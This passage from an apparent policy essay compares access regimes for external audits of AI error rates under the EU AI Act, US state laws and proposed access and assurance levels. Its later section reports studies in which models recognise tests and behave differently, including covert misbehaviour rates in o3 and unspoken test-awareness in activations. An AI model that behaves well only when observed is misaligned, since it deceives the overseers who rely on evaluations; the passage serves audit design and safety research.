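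The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is about four times as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluators had, and it is ample for measuring an ordinary error rate. If an expert needs ten minutes to check an answer, one person can grade 1,000 answers in about 21 working days, and five people can do it in just over four. Confirming the claim of one severe hallucination per 100,000 notes would take 300,000 checks, which would require more than 300 experts working full-time for 20 days.

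Another provision, Measure 3.5, covers external monitoring after release, when the error rate in actual use can first be measured. It gives evaluators access to the chain of thought and to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Those versions are useful for looking for dangerous abilities, but measuring errors requires the version that customers use, with its filters, search tool and system prompt in place.

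The Code's scope is a bigger obstacle than its access terms. Its four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists hallucination and a lack of reliable performance among the model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk, so a developer may have to consider false answers as part of a larger danger. But a chatbot that gets parking rules wrong 30% of the time would not obviously count as a systemic risk.

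The European Commission has stronger powers than any private auditor. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can do this to check compliance when documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Act leaves the detailed procedure to implementing rules. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

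Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' obligations. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 92 gives no right of access to an auditor hired by a hospital, because the power belongs to the Commission.

### Where the AI Act does deal with accuracy

The Act's rules for high-risk systems deal more directly with error rates. They cover AI used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. Software that drafts clinical notes would come under these rules only if it fell into one of the high-risk categories, for example as part of a medical device that needs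 outside approval.

Annex VII sets an order of access for systems that need outside assessment under the Act's own procedure. The assessor, called a notified body, examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and run tests itself if the developer's are inadequate. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

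That order fits the measurements in earlier sections, where good questions, reference answers and deployment records helped far more in measuring an error rate than reading activations did. It also keeps weight-level access available for the case that can't be resolved from text. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for most uses, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for regulated products.

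### American rules

American developers have mostly granted access voluntarily. Anthropic says that it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that pledge by giving auditors as little as a customer account or as much as on-site access.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing new models. It doesn't require developers to give any evaluators access. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which excludes everyday errors. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on severe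 harm. The governor's office said at the signing that the act would take effect on 1 January 2027. Brundage and colleagues rate both laws as covering unintended system behaviour only in part, and the EU Code as covering it fully.

The Texas settlement with Pieces is still the American case most directly relevant to hallucination rates. It concerned advertising claims and was not based on an AI safety law. The settlement gave the company a reason to hire an independent auditor but did not specify what access the auditor must have.

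Buyers can fill that gap by contract. Apollo cites two sections of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law, as a basis for standard evaluations of frontier AI that the government buys for high-stakes uses. A hospital already holds the patient records, and before signing it can also make the purchase conditional on receiving the system prompt, notice of model changes and permission to publish the measured error rate.

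### Charnock and colleagues' access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access as a guide to what "appropriate" could mean under the Code. They designed the levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, raw reasoning, earlier versions, versions without safety training, filters on or off | System prompt, tools, statements about internal tests | Minor updates, low-risk models |
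| AL2 | Log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning, filter responses | Run-time settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to filters | Full test reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data | Step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

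AL1 and AL2 come with at least 20 business days, and AL3 with more. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that meeting one of its standards doesn't guarantee compliance.

They consider it clear that developers can provide AL2 today, because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing safeguards to handle any that remain. They class it as the state of the art because companies have offered such access before. Their evidence for log-probabilities is a 2023 OpenAI document. OpenAI has since withdrawn log-probabilities from its strongest models, so an evaluator who asks for AL2 may now be asking for something that ordinary customers no longer have.

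One argument for log-probabilities at AL2 is that they reduce the variance of results, so evaluators can reach statistically significant findings with fewer samples. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this could partly make up for a short evaluation. As shown earlier, though, log-probabilities only reduce the number of queries, and an auditor with a week can usually send all the queries needed. Auditors run out of experts' time for grading instead, and log-probabilities don't reduce the grading of free-text answers.

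Auditors receive the system prompt at AL1 but get run-time settings only at AL2, alongside fine-tuning and log-probabilities. This order is also awkward for measuring unreliability, because an auditor needs to know the product's usual settings before measuring any error rate. Revealing a temperature or a reasoning limit gives away very little. The methods of the developer's internal tests, including sample sizes and confidence intervals, would also help someone check a published error rate, and disclosing them raises none of the extraction risks of log-probabilities.

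None of the three levels includes usage records. Omitting them is reasonable when auditors are looking for dangerous capabilities, because the concern is what a model can do for one determined user. But an average error rate depends on what most people ask. Without usage records, even an auditor with AL3 access could report an error rate of 10% for the chatbot in the earlier example, when its users experience 16.8%.

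Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators and companies use their taxonomy to choose different depths of access for the model and for information. For example, a company worried about its trade secrets might offer deeper model access but less information. The reverse is usually better for measuring error rates, with auditors getting text output from the model and much fuller information about how people use it.

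### Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, and especially by how much the auditor has to trust the company. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access | Length and cost | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Text, reasoning and logits from several versions; limited internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
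| AAL-2 | Some access to internals; samples of logs; incident records; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

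They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

Brundage and colleagues include logits, from which an auditor can compute log-probabilities, in AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues don't provide log-probabilities until AL2. The two papers appeared in the same month and share two authors, so this difference shows how unsettled the question is. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples. Yet when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol five months later, OpenAI's list of what it provided did not include logits.

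A higher assurance level gives more protection against a company that misleads the auditor, but it doesn't make an error rate more precise. With 1,000 random answers and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is 1.9 points at every level. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the developer's internal tests, which can expose cherry-picked results, and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. Both checks are useful when measuring an error rate, and neither requires access to activations. Repeating a test requires its questions and grading rules, and the substitution tests described earlier need only text or log-probabilities.

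Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That wording would be too vague for an audit of errors, because the error rate that such a finding can rule out depends on the sample size. Finding no severe errors in 3,000 random notes supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the severe error rate, while finding none in 30 supports a limit of only about 10%. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly cautioned in its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

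Cost is another reason not to apply these levels unchanged. At $20 an answer, expert grading of 1,000 answers costs $20,000, and an AAL-1 audit would cost 15 to 30 times as much. Most of that money would pay for work on risks other than unreliability. The paper that proposes the levels lists harm from "an unreliable performance profile" as a kind of unintended behaviour and gives false medical information as an example of a harmful failure, but it focuses on failures that could plausibly cause large-scale harm. In checking its categories against 300 recorded incidents, it excludes an AI system's invented citations in a machine learning book because the harm was not very significant.

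One of their general rules would transfer well. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. For example, the chatbot that gets 4% of general-knowledge questions wrong also gets 30% of questions about local rules wrong. If its developer won't disclose how often users ask each kind, the auditor can publish the full range of 4% to 30% and decline to certify any claimed error rate below 30%. A developer whose chatbot has a lower overall error rate would then have a reason to share the figures.

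### AEF-1 and Apollo's case for white-box access

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations instead of graded levels. METR (2025), whose staff contributed to the standard, says it covers independence, access and transparency. AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, the relevant information can include system prompts, training data, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, and evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can.

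Tying access to the characteristic being tested works better for measuring error rates than setting a fixed tier. Under AEF-1, an auditor could argue for access to usage shares and the live system prompt, but would have no particular grounds to request gradients. However, "sufficient" is open to dispute. A developer might call a customer account sufficient, and the auditor would then have to show how wrong the result could be, perhaps with a calculation like the one for the two mixes of questions.

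Apollo's proposal goes furthest on model access. It starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the model o3. When Apollo removed passages where the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages in a different set of cases lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow this kind of editing.

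Apollo argues that reading a model's reasoning is not enough either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations and found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants "steerable endpoints", interfaces for suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

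This argument is strong for tests of deception, which fail if a model behaves well only when observed, but it is weaker for factual errors. Suppose a model recognised a test in 6.5% of cases and made half as many errors in those. A true error rate of 10% would then appear as 9.7%, a difference far smaller than the 1.9-point margin of error from 1,000 questions. The distortion could be larger with exam-style questions, which models recognise almost every time. An auditor can check for this by rewording the questions as ordinary requests, as described earlier. A steerable endpoint would be a useful second check, though steering alters the model and so could change the error rate for other reasons.

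Apollo's last recommendation, and the most useful for measuring unreliability, is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that such access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Apollo proposes this for loss-of-control tests, but it also suits tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI has graded its models' claims in real ChatGPT conversations, which outsiders can't do. Under the same rule, an auditor could ask OpenAI to run an independent grading procedure on a random sample of those conversations and return the counts.
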